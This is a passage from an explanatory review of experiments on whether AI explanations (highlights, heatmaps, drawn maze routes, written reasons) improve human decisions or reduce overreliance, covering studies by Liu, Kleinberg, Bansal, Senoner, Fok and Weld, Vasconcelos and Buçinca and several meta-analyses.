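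The third experiment compared the simple classifier with BERT, which was more accurate at 90.9%. Half the participants studied the spaced-repetition examples and half had no tutorial. During the test, all of them saw highlighted words but no predicted label. With the simple model's coloured words, participants' accuracy was 64.1% without the tutorial and 72.8% with it. With LIME's coloured words for BERT, their accuracy was 59.2% without the tutorial and 64.9% with it. A third pair of groups saw words ranked by BERT's attention, internal numbers that govern how much the model draws on each word. Attention doesn't show which label a word supports, so these highlights had only one colour. These groups scored 54.1% without the tutorial and 58.2% with it.

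The more accurate model therefore produced the less helpful explanations. The model may not be the only cause. LIME only approximates BERT, so the comparison changes both the model and the quality of the explanation. The simple model's fixed word weights are also easier to learn from ten examples than BERT's patterns, because BERT can treat the same word differently depending on the words around it.

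### Letting people experiment with the model

Many participants had complained that they did not know why a word mattered. One remedy is to let them change the input and see how the prediction changes. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, built such a tool for linear classifiers on three tasks. In two of them, participants used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether the person would break the terms of pretrial release (the ICPSR dataset) or reoffend within two years (COMPAS). In the third, they read a short online biography and decided whether its subject was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

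In the interactive version, participants could make a defendant older or remove a prior arrest and see whether the prediction changed. For biographies, they could delete any word, change how many words the tool highlighted and look up each word's weight. The static version showed coloured highlights and the predicted label.

Liu and colleagues also changed the test cases. Experimenters usually split one dataset at random into training and test cases, which helps the model because the test cases resemble those it was trained on. People might contribute more when the cases are unfamiliar to the model. They therefore trained the models without young defendants (under 25 in one dataset and under 26 in the other) or biographies shorter than 281 characters, and tested each participant on ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases.

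| Task | People alone, familiar | Model, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Fifteen students first tried the tools over Zoom. They either ignored the interactive controls or played with them at length. "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do," one said. As with "Chicago", they rejected patterns that went against intuition. One could not see why a violent offence made the model less likely to predict a violation. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful while awaiting trial, but the tool displayed only the weight, not a reason for it. In response to these sessions, the researchers added a video and a counter to encourage people to use the controls.

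The main experiment had 1,296 Mechanical Turk workers per task, 216 in each of six conditions. Some groups had explanations only during training, some had them during both training and test, and one had none. Interactive explanations never led to significantly higher accuracy than static ones, and they did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In the two defendant tasks, no kind of help significantly improved accuracy over working alone. In the biography task, help during the test did improve accuracy. Every group that had help also saw the predicted label, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations improved accuracy beyond the label alone.

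In both defendant tasks, participants were still significantly more likely to call the help useful when it was interactive. The interactive conditions took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. The tool may also have drawn attention to the wrong facts. In the pretrial task, people who had used it were more likely to name age and offence type among the facts that had most influenced them, and less likely to name prior convictions, one of the three best predictors. In the reoffending task, they were more likely to name race and sex. Race correlates with the recorded outcomes in that dataset, so relying on it was not necessarily a prediction error, but Liu and colleagues worried that the tool might reinforce existing biases.

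The gap between assisted people and the model was smaller on unfamiliar cases, in large part because the model did worse on them, and no group beat the model significantly. In the pretrial task, where the unfamiliar cases involved young defendants, people also agreed with fewer of the model's mistakes on those cases. The same drop occurred in the group that worked alone and never saw a prediction, so it doesn't show that explanations encouraged critical oversight. People's own judgements coincided less often with the model's errors on young defendants.

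### When people can overrule the machine

People can also lose the benefit of a good model by ignoring it, as they did in an experiment with a different kind of lie. For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 statements about people's plans for the coming week. Truthful writers described their own most important activity. Liars were given someone else's plan, confirmed that it did not apply to them, and then wrote as if it were their own.

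The machine was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used word counts in 93 categories, such as emotional or social language. The researchers had 586 people judge 325 statements that the machine had not been trained on, using a slider from certainly truthful to certainly deceptive. The slider started in the middle for one group and at the machine's estimate for another, who could move it anywhere. A third group could move it no more than ten points from that estimate.

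| Who judged | Accuracy | Lies caught | Truths recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

When people could overrule the machine, the benefit of its estimate was lost. They agreed with it on 46.8% of statements, while people who had never seen its estimate agreed on 47.1%, so the estimate had practically no influence on their verdicts. Kleinberg and Verschuere attribute this to truth bias, the tendency to assume that others are honest. The ten-point limit preserved most of the machine's accuracy, but people didn't improve on it, even where the machine was nearly undecided and one would most hope for human help.

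The judges received no explanations and no information about the machine's accuracy, and more than half of its estimates were within ten points of the middle of the scale, so they had little reason to defer to it. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggested that people might trust a more transparent machine more, but did not test this.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) varied what people knew about a lie detector but did not explain its predictions. The analysis covered 373 participants, who each judged ten statements about events such as surgery or a car accident. They received advice from a fictitious detector that was either 54% or 89% accurate, and saw how confident it was in each verdict. The researchers measured how well people separated lies from truths by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen lie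 is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. People with the better detector scored 0.76, well above chance but far below the detector's own 0.90. People with the worse one scored 0.57, not significantly different from its 0.54.

Participants moved the detector's "deceptive" verdicts about 19 points towards the truthful end of a 100-point scale, but moved its "truthful" verdicts only about 5 points towards the deceptive end. The more confident a "deceptive" verdict was, the further they departed from it. Loconte and colleagues connect this with truth bias and the social consequences of calling someone a liar. But participants would produce much the same pattern if they hedged towards the middle of the scale and leaned towards believing people, so the detector's confidence may not itself have made them resist.

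### Did people understand the cues or follow the machine?

People readily discard good advice, so a tutorial could improve their scores just by making them more willing to use what the machine shows. The fairest test of understanding is therefore how well they do without any help from the machine. In that test, the hotel tutorials raised scores by 3.2 to 6.3 points. Participants had no prediction to follow, so the gain reflects real learning, but they still scored only around 60% on a task where the classifier scored 86%. Liu and colleagues found no significant gain from training alone in their two defendant tasks, even though participants had to take a quiz on which facts counted for and against each outcome.

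The spaced-repetition tutorial appeared in two of the hotel experiments, which allows a more exact comparison. It was worth 3.3 points to people who had no help during the test, and 8.7 points to people who saw coloured highlights. So the lesson paid off most when the machine's evidence was on the screen. Participants had probably learned that red means fake and that the colours are reliable. The ten examples would certainly have encouraged that belief, since the classifier happened to be right about all of them. A lesson without a single mistake gives people no practice in noticing one. (Better knowledge of the cues might also help people use the colours, so the extra 5.4 points need not all be deference.)

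Compliance alone does not explain one result. Trained participants who saw coloured highlights and the label agreed with the label 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.7% for those who saw the heatmap and label in 2019, but were about equally accurate. They accepted 61.1% of the wrong labels, compared with 74.1% in 2019. Someone who agreed with the machine equally often but at random would have scored 68.1%, so being selective gained the trained participants about four percentage points, compared with 1.3 in 2019. The figures for wrong labels again come from only about 200 judgements per condition, but a difference of 13 points is probably not just noise.

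The colours may explain this. A review with five red and five green words gave the classifier mixed evidence, which makes a classifier more likely to be wrong. Participants could have used the balance of colours as a measure of confidence without understanding why any of the words mattered. No group saw the coloured highlights and the label without the tutorial, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the tutorial from that of the colours. Adding more reassurance seems to have made participants less selective, because they accepted 70.5% of the wrong labels when the guidelines and the accuracy statement were on screen.

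## Does an explanation improve decisions beyond the AI's answer alone?

The hotel-review classifier was far more accurate than the people it helped. Other experimenters have chosen tasks where people and models are closer in accuracy, and some have tested whether people do better when they see the model's answer and an explanation than when they see only the answer.

### Predicting income and reoffending

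*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison on two tasks. In one, participants used facts from US census records, such as a person's occupation and education, to judge whether that person had a high or low income. In the other, they used the COMPAS data to predict reoffending. The AI was a small neural network for the income task and a support vector machine for the reoffending task.

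The researchers recruited 300 Mechanical Turk workers, 50 for each of three conditions in each task. One group had no help, another saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a rule produced by Anchor. Everyone judged 50 people after ten practice cases and learned the correct answer each time. Guessing would have scored 50%.

| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average accuracy | 83.9% | 69.2% |
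| Prediction against no help | Better (*p* < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Prediction and rule against no help | Better (*p* < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Prediction and rule against prediction alone | No significant difference (*p* = 0.28) | No significant difference |

The reoffending task left little room for any kind of help. People scored 63.7% on their own, and copying every AI prediction would have gained them only 5.5 points. Alufaisan and colleagues deny that their null result reflects a lack of statistical power, and they planned the experiment to detect a medium-sized effect. But with 50 people per group and scores that vary by about nine points from person to person, it could reliably detect only a difference of roughly five points or more. If the rules raised scores by two or three points, the experiment would probably have missed it.

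The best predictor of a participant's accuracy was the model's accuracy on the cases that participant saw, which varied because each participant received a different random sample. For each extra point of model accuracy, participants scored about 0.7 points higher, whether or not they saw rules. The model's influence may not explain all of this, because cases that are easy for a model may also be easy for a person. The analysis left out participants who worked alone, whose results could have shown how much of the relationship exists without the model's predictions.

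Participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, and the rules did not significantly change this. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions predicted more accurately than the model on their own sample. Ten of them were in the reoffending group that saw no rules.

### When people are as accurate as the model

How much an explanation can gain by persuasion alone depends on how much better the model is than the person. Suppose a participant is right in a share *h* of cases, the model is right in a share *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she drops her own answer for the model's in a randomly chosen share *s* of cases, then

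change in accuracy = *s* × (*p* − *h*)

For hotel reviews, where the model was 36 points more accurate than participants, deferring to it in a tenth of cases would add 3.6 points to a participant's accuracy. If she and the model were each right 84% of the time, deferring would add nothing. She would already agree with 84% of the model's correct answers and 16% of its wrong ones, and deferring in a tenth of cases would raise those figures by 1.6 and 8.4 points. The smaller increase applies to far more answers, so the gain and the loss cancel exactly.

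When people and the AI are equally accurate, an explanation is less likely to improve people's accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI. It must lead them to defer when the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same for Amazon book reviews, or answered questions from the law-school admission test (LSAT). The researchers further trained RoBERTa, a neural language model similar to BERT, for each task. They picked 50 reviews of each kind on which the model was 84% accurate, to bring it close to people in pilot studies, who had scored 87% on beer and 85% on books. On the 20 LSAT questions, the model scored 65% and pilot participants 67%. In the review tasks, participants earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the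 model.

The researchers tried several forms of explanation, with around 100 participants in each condition.

- **Reasons for the predicted answer.** In the reviews, this meant highlighting the words that LIME found most influential.
- **Reasons for the top two answers.** The display added the case for the model's second choice, in a different colour.
- **Adaptive explanations.** Participants saw reasons for one answer when the model was confident and for two when it was not.

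For some groups, one of the researchers replaced LIME's highlights with a short, convincing passage chosen by hand. The researchers wrote all the LSAT explanations themselves, condensing a preparation book's reasons for each correct answer and making up a supporting argument for each wrong one.

The comparison group saw the model's prediction and its confidence. This baseline is harder to beat than the prediction alone, because confidence is already a good guide to when to be careful. In both review tasks, seven of the model's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews where it was less confident.

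On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the model's prediction and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted answer. In all three tasks, people with the model's help did better than either people or the model alone, so the tasks allowed complementary performance. But no form of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing just the prediction and confidence, and the hand-picked passages did no better than LIME's.

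For beer reviews, the spread of the scores gives a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of highlights, from 2.5 points worse to about half a point better. This is good evidence against a useful benefit from highlights.

In the beer and LSAT tasks, people who saw reasons for the predicted answer were more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average does not show. The LSAT explanations may have been especially misleading, since every wrong answer came with an argument written to sound as good as the one for the right answer.

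In the book review task, however, the highlights raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews that the model got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who saw the correct answer after each review and may have learned to rely on the model less.

The adaptive explanations made people less likely to follow the model when it was unsure, but did not significantly improve accuracy. After rejecting a prediction, participants still had to find the right answer themselves, and they got no warning about the model's confident mistakes.

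People liked some of these explanations more than their scores justified. In the beer task, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked passages found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the prediction and confidence. Few seem to have used explanations to check the model. In 409 participants' descriptions of how they had worked, 17 people mentioned doing so, while 29 said they had used the explanations to read faster.

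### What happens when researchers pool the experiments

A meta-analysis combines many experiments, so it can detect small effects that a single experiment might miss. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of participants' scores. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, about what it was in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of one percentage point.

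Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, searched for experiments on people who made decisions with an AI's help. They included experiments that used a classification task, measured accuracy, assigned a different group of people to each condition, and had one group work alone. Nine of the 393 articles they found qualified.

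*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis that the terms "augmentation" and "synergy" come from, had a broader scope. It included 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Experiments qualified whether or not the AI explained its answers, but they had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together.

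| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Effect (95% interval) | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Answer and explanation against answer alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Answer and explanation against people alone | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 98% |

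*I*² estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments instead of chance.

The effect of 0.07 measures what explanations add to the AI's answer. It comes from 11 comparisons with 999 participants and is not significantly different from zero. The effect of 0.59 also includes the benefit of the answer itself.

The effect also varies a lot around the average of 0.07. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new experiment is likely to fall, of −0.59 to 0.74. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of ten points, an explanation could plausibly lower them by about six points or raise them by about seven.

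That average leaves out some of the most relevant experiments. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, so by that definition Bansal and colleagues had no group that saw only the AI's answer. The same was true of the experiments on the hotel tutorials and on Liu and colleagues' interactive tools. Schemmer and colleagues included all of these experiments only in the comparison with people working alone.

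Vaccaro and colleagues compared the results of experiments that provided explanations with those of experiments that did not. They found no significant difference on either standard and suggested that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups of experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and models, and those differences could easily obscure a benefit of two or three points. Vaccaro and colleagues also had too few studies to test whether explanations help only in combination with something else.

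The result did depend on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

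Berger, Rieger and colleagues (2025) later analysed the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They linked explanations to better results only where participants also learned the correct answers as they went along. But such feedback is not enough by itself, since Alufaisan and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues both gave it after every case and still found no significant benefit from explanations.

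*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the largest and most recent meta-analysis of explanations. It combined 27 articles on classification tasks, with 7,706 participants in the comparison between explained and unexplained answers. On average, explanations improved performance slightly, but studies at greater risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

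### Experiments in which explanations helped

The clearest benefits come from two experiments with professionals, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Factory workers at Siemens looked for defects in pictures of electronic products, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score from 0 to 100 for each image. In each experiment, one group also saw a heatmap marking the areas behind the score, so the two groups differed only in whether they had the explanation.

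The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on images with a problem and on images without one. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% among 48 factory workers, and from 79.1% to 83.8% among 113 radiologists. The model alone scored 95.6% on the factory task and 82.2% on the radiology task, so on average both groups did slightly better with heatmaps than the model did alone.

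Senoner and colleagues also reported how many defects and lesions people found. Balanced accuracy is the average of people's accuracy on images with a problem and on images without one, so readers can use these figures to work out how people did on the images without a problem.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective products caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
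| Faultless products passed | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Lung lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Clear X-rays recognised | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |

The radiologists' entire gain came from X-rays without lesions, where the model was 25 points more accurate than radiologists who saw only its score. They did not improve at finding lesions, which they already did much better than the model. With the heatmap, they accepted 82.1% of the model's correct predictions, up from 72.4% without it, but overruled 50.8% of its wrong ones, down from 57.7%. Agreeing more often with a model that rarely raised false alarms would explain most of this pattern.

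The factory result is harder to attribute to persuasion, because workers with heatmaps both accepted more of the AI's correct predictions (98.6%, against 93.5% without heatmaps) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9% against 86.4%). They spent no more time on each picture. A heatmap marks a spot on the circuit board, and everyone in the experiment had a picture of a faultless product to compare that spot with. The result shows that an explanation can do more than make people agree with the AI, though the size of the benefit may not carry over elsewhere because the workers all came from one shift at one factory.

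A preregistered experiment with a much newer model found a smaller benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a large language model, gave advice based on each car's photographs and specifications. Three automotive experts decided the correct answers, and the model's advice was right 75% of the time.

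Half the participants saw only the model's overall verdict, while the others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and one based on the specifications. In each half, some participants also saw written reasons for the advice.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 63.8% |
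| Overall verdict with reasons | 63.9% | 71.8% | 60.0% |
| Overall and separate verdicts with reasons | 66.9% | 77.4% | 64.6% |

The written reasons raised accuracy by 2.9 points, averaged over the two displays. This effect was narrowly significant in the one-sided test that Mishra and colleagues had planned (*p* = 0.025). The reasons made people accept correct advice more often but did not significantly change how often they overruled wrong advice. There was also no sign that people had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

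More frequent agreement with the AI explains most of the 2.9-point gain. When the advice is right 75% of the time, someone who agrees with it at a rate of *t*, regardless of whether it is right, scores 0.25 + 0.5*t*. The reasons raised overall agreement from 67.5% to 71.5%, which by this formula adds 2.0 points. The remaining 0.9 points would have to come from people choosing better when to agree, but the experiment was too small to distinguish that effect from zero.

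More troublingly, participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the photograph and specification verdicts matched, whether the advice was right or wrong. They accepted 80.0% of the correct advice instead of 70.8%, and overruled only 25.0% of the wrong advice instead of 37.5%. A match was no evidence that the advice was correct, because Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the advice was right equally often whether the verdicts matched or conflicted. Seeing the verdicts conflict did not change participants' decisions.

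Everyone in the experiment saw the model's advice, so there is no direct measure of how well they judge prices without it. But all four groups scored well below the model's 75%, and when people are less accurate than the model, agreeing with it more often usually improves their decisions. Mishra and colleagues warn that if people were more reliable than the model, the same increase in agreement could make their decisions worse.

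## When do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

Most of the explanations described so far led people to follow the model more often but did little to help them notice when it was wrong. The heatmaps in the Siemens factory were an exception. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that such exceptions are rare because an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person check the model's answer, and few explanations do that.

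### The argument from verification

Fok and Weld consider a person who makes the final decision on a single case after seeing a model's answer and perhaps an explanation. They ask when she can do better than either she or the model could alone. Their argument has four steps.

1. She must accept the model's answer in some cases and reject it in others. If she always accepts it, she does exactly as well as the model, and if she always ignores it, she does as well as she would have done alone.
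2. To choose the right cases, she needs a way to find out whether a particular answer is correct.
3. An explanation of how the model arrived at its answer usually doesn't show whether the answer is correct.
4. Checking takes effort. If it takes as much work to check an answer with the explanation as to solve the problem from scratch, she might as well solve it.

An explanation therefore helps when it makes checking an answer easier than finding one. Many problems in computer science have this property. For example, it may take a very long time to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

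The ability to check is worth a great deal. Suppose a model is right in a share *p* of cases, and a person working alone is right in a share *h*. If she can always tell whether the model is right, and solves the remaining cases herself, then

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*

as long as the cases that the model gets wrong are no harder for her than the others. Fok and Weld give the example of sorting images into 1,000 categories with a model that is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%. The gain is larger with a better model. If a person and a model are each right 84% of the time, she gains nothing by simply deferring to the model more often, but perfect checking would take her to 97%.

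### A maze, a review and a cited passage

The clearest case is a maze. A model claims that there is a route from the entrance to the exit, and draws it. Finding a route may mean exploring many dead ends, but a person can check the drawn one quickly, and if it never crosses a wall, the claim is true. If it does cross a wall, the model has failed to support its claim, but the claim could still be true, so the person has to search for another route.

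A small change to the question can remove the benefit of an explanation. Suppose the maze has three exits, and the model says which is nearest and draws the route to it. The person can confirm that the route is open, but she can't tell whether that exit is the nearest without working out the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that the drawing would help only if it showed the shortest route to each exit.

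Highlighted words are much harder to use for checking a model's answer. In Fok and Weld's example, a film review praises the special effects and the theme, complains about the characters, and ends by calling the film terrible. If a model labels the review positive and highlights the praise, the highlighted words look like good evidence. To discover that the label is wrong, the reader has to read the rest, which means doing the whole task herself. Highlights are even less use for detecting fake hotel reviews, because a reader can't settle whether a review is fake even by reading all of it. Shading "Chicago" dark blue shows that the classifier relied on that word, but the reader still can't tell who wrote the review. That may be why random shading produced so much of the heatmap's effect in Lai and Tan's experiment.

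The same kind of highlighting can work far better when it marks a cited passage. For example, a model might be asked where Albert Einstein was born, answer "Ulm", and highlight the sentence in an encyclopaedia article that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the article can check the answer at a glance. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends less on its format than on what the reader can do with it in that task. This fits the factory result, where the heatmap marked a spot that workers could compare with a picture of a faultless product. It also fits Haag's finding that the type of explanation made no significant difference on average.

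If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than many researchers have assumed. People often reach an answer by intuition and then find an argument for it. The argument doesn't describe how they got the answer, but it can still show that the answer is correct. By contrast, a full list of the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check a prediction.

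As evidence, Fok and Weld compiled a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in only five, and in all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. The remaining three include two of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, where people did just as well without the explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which five allowed checking after the results were known. Four of those five experiments involved answering factual or multiple-choice questions, and the fifth involved mazes. These tasks differ from predicting income or reoffending in many ways besides how easily people can check the answer.

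### Where the argument is open to doubt

The second step may require too much. A person can choose well between her own answer and the model's without checking either, if she knows when the model tends to fail. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers, who leave the camera's automatic exposure on most of the time but override it in snow. Over many cases, explanations might teach people when a model tends to fail. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what a model can do, and their argument doesn't rule this out, because it is about one isolated decision.

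An explanation can also give people reason to doubt an answer without showing whether it is right. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. Models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, as in the film review, so the explanation raises no suspicion. And when the reasons are bad, the answer may still be right. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier of posts about religion relied on irrelevant words but was usually right, so a person who rejected its answers whenever its reasons looked silly would probably have rejected many correct ones. Even when the suspicion is justified, the person still has to work out the right answer.

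In some tasks, nobody can check the answer at the time of the decision. Two loan applicants may look identical on paper, yet one repays the loan and the other doesn't. If a bank clerk follows the model's advice on both, it would be odd to say that she relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to ask whether she followed the model when it was *expected* to do better than she would. By that standard, an explanation could be useful if it gave her a better idea of the odds, even if it didn't help her check the answer. This benefit might be small, and the experiments on reoffending don't rule out a small one.

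The theory also risks being circular. Fok and Weld treat checkability as a matter of degree, and say that an explanation that draws only 90% of a maze route may still save enough effort to help. That seems reasonable, but unless someone measures the effort of checking in advance, a supporter of the theory can explain any failure by saying that checking must have been too hard. A proper test has to vary the difficulty of checking and keep everything else the same.

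### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran such a test with mazes. They think people weigh, often without noticing, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. A person given an answer can solve the problem alone, check the answer or accept it. Accepting takes no effort but leaves the person with a wrong answer when the AI is wrong. If people decide this way, overreliance should fall when an explanation makes checking much easier than solving, and when a correct answer is worth more.

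The researchers ran five experiments with 731 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Participants had to find which of four possible exits was the right one in mazes measuring 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. One group saw only the AI's chosen exit. Another also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and a third read the route as a list of steps, such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully could find the mistake.

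The table gives the estimated effects on overreliance. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone against answer with drawn route | Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Answer alone against answer with drawn route | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Answer alone against answer with drawn route | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
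| Written steps against drawn route | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written steps against drawn route | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent against 50 cents per correct maze | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, and are probably log-odds, a scale for yes-or-no outcomes. In that case, an effect of 1.74 would be large. If half the people who saw only the answer accepted a given mistake, about 15% would accept it when they also saw the route.

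The drawn route clearly reduced overreliance in the large mazes, and a later experiment with 114 new participants found the same effect. In an exploratory analysis, the route also made people more accurate overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help when a task is hard enough that people would rather check the explanation than do the task themselves. The evidence that difficulty matters is not conclusive, because the intervals for the small and medium mazes are wide enough to include the effect found in the large ones. The route may also have helped in those mazes. Even without the route, people accepted wrong answers less often in small mazes than in medium ones, so there was less overreliance for the route to reduce.

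The written steps more strongly support the idea that the effort of checking matters. They describe a route, as the drawing does, but readers have to trace it themselves, one word at a time. Overreliance was higher with written steps than with the drawing in both medium and large mazes. People who read the steps accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. One weakness is that the researchers recruited the people who read written steps separately and compared them with people from the first experiment, instead of randomly assigning a single pool of participants to the two displays.

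In another experiment, the researchers made the AI's mistakes almost impossible to miss. One display stopped drawing the route when it reached a wall, and another turned the rest of the route blue. None of the 15 people who saw the blue warning accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people won't follow an AI when they can plainly see that it is wrong, but the result has little bearing on real systems, because a program that can locate the mistake to colour the route could correct the answer instead.

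People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one. They may therefore be more careless in experiments that pay a few cents per correct answer, as Lai and Tan's did, than they would be if the decision mattered to them.

To measure how much people valued the explanations, the researchers had 76 participants choose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for solving it with the explanation as well. The computer adjusted the smaller reward after each choice to estimate what the explanation was worth to that person. People gave up 17 more credits for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one, and 19 more for a drawn route than for written steps. These sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but the method offers a way around the circularity problem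 because a researcher could measure what an explanation is worth to people before predicting whether it will reduce overreliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also used their account to reinterpret Bansal and colleagues' results. They suggested that judging whether a beer review is positive may have been too easy for explanations to save any work, and that the explanations for the law-school questions may have been too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but they show how easily the account can be made to fit a disappointing result. The account also doesn't explain every failure. Reading a hotel review takes little effort, but most people cannot recognise a fake however hard they try, because they don't know what to look for, and an explanation that only saved them work would not teach them.

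### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to keep the explanation the same but make it harder for people to accept an answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrows this idea from medicine, where "cognitive forcing functions" such as checklists and compulsory pauses are meant to stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

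The researchers showed 199 Mechanical Turk workers pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement that had few carbohydrates but tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements. Its explanations gave the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. Participants could check part of this by comparing the list of ingredients with the picture.

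Each participant worked under one of six conditions.

- **No AI.** Participants decided alone.
- **Explanation.** The suggestions and explanations appeared at once.
- **Explanation and confidence.** The display also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure.
- **On demand.** Participants saw the suggestions and explanations only if they clicked a button.
- **Update.** Participants chose first, then saw the AI's suggestions and could change their minds.
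- **Wait.** The suggestions appeared after 30 seconds.

People who had to click, wait or make their own choice before seeing the AI's explanations accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the explanations at once. They still relied on the AI in some cases where they would have done better without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing people to think also made them follow fewer of the AI's correct suggestions. By contrast, explanations in earlier experiments often raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike.

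Participants found the designs that worked best harder to use, liked them less and trusted the AI less when they used them. A company that chooses a design by asking users what they prefer may therefore choose the one that leaves them most prone to overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this trade-off between how well a design works and how much users like it.

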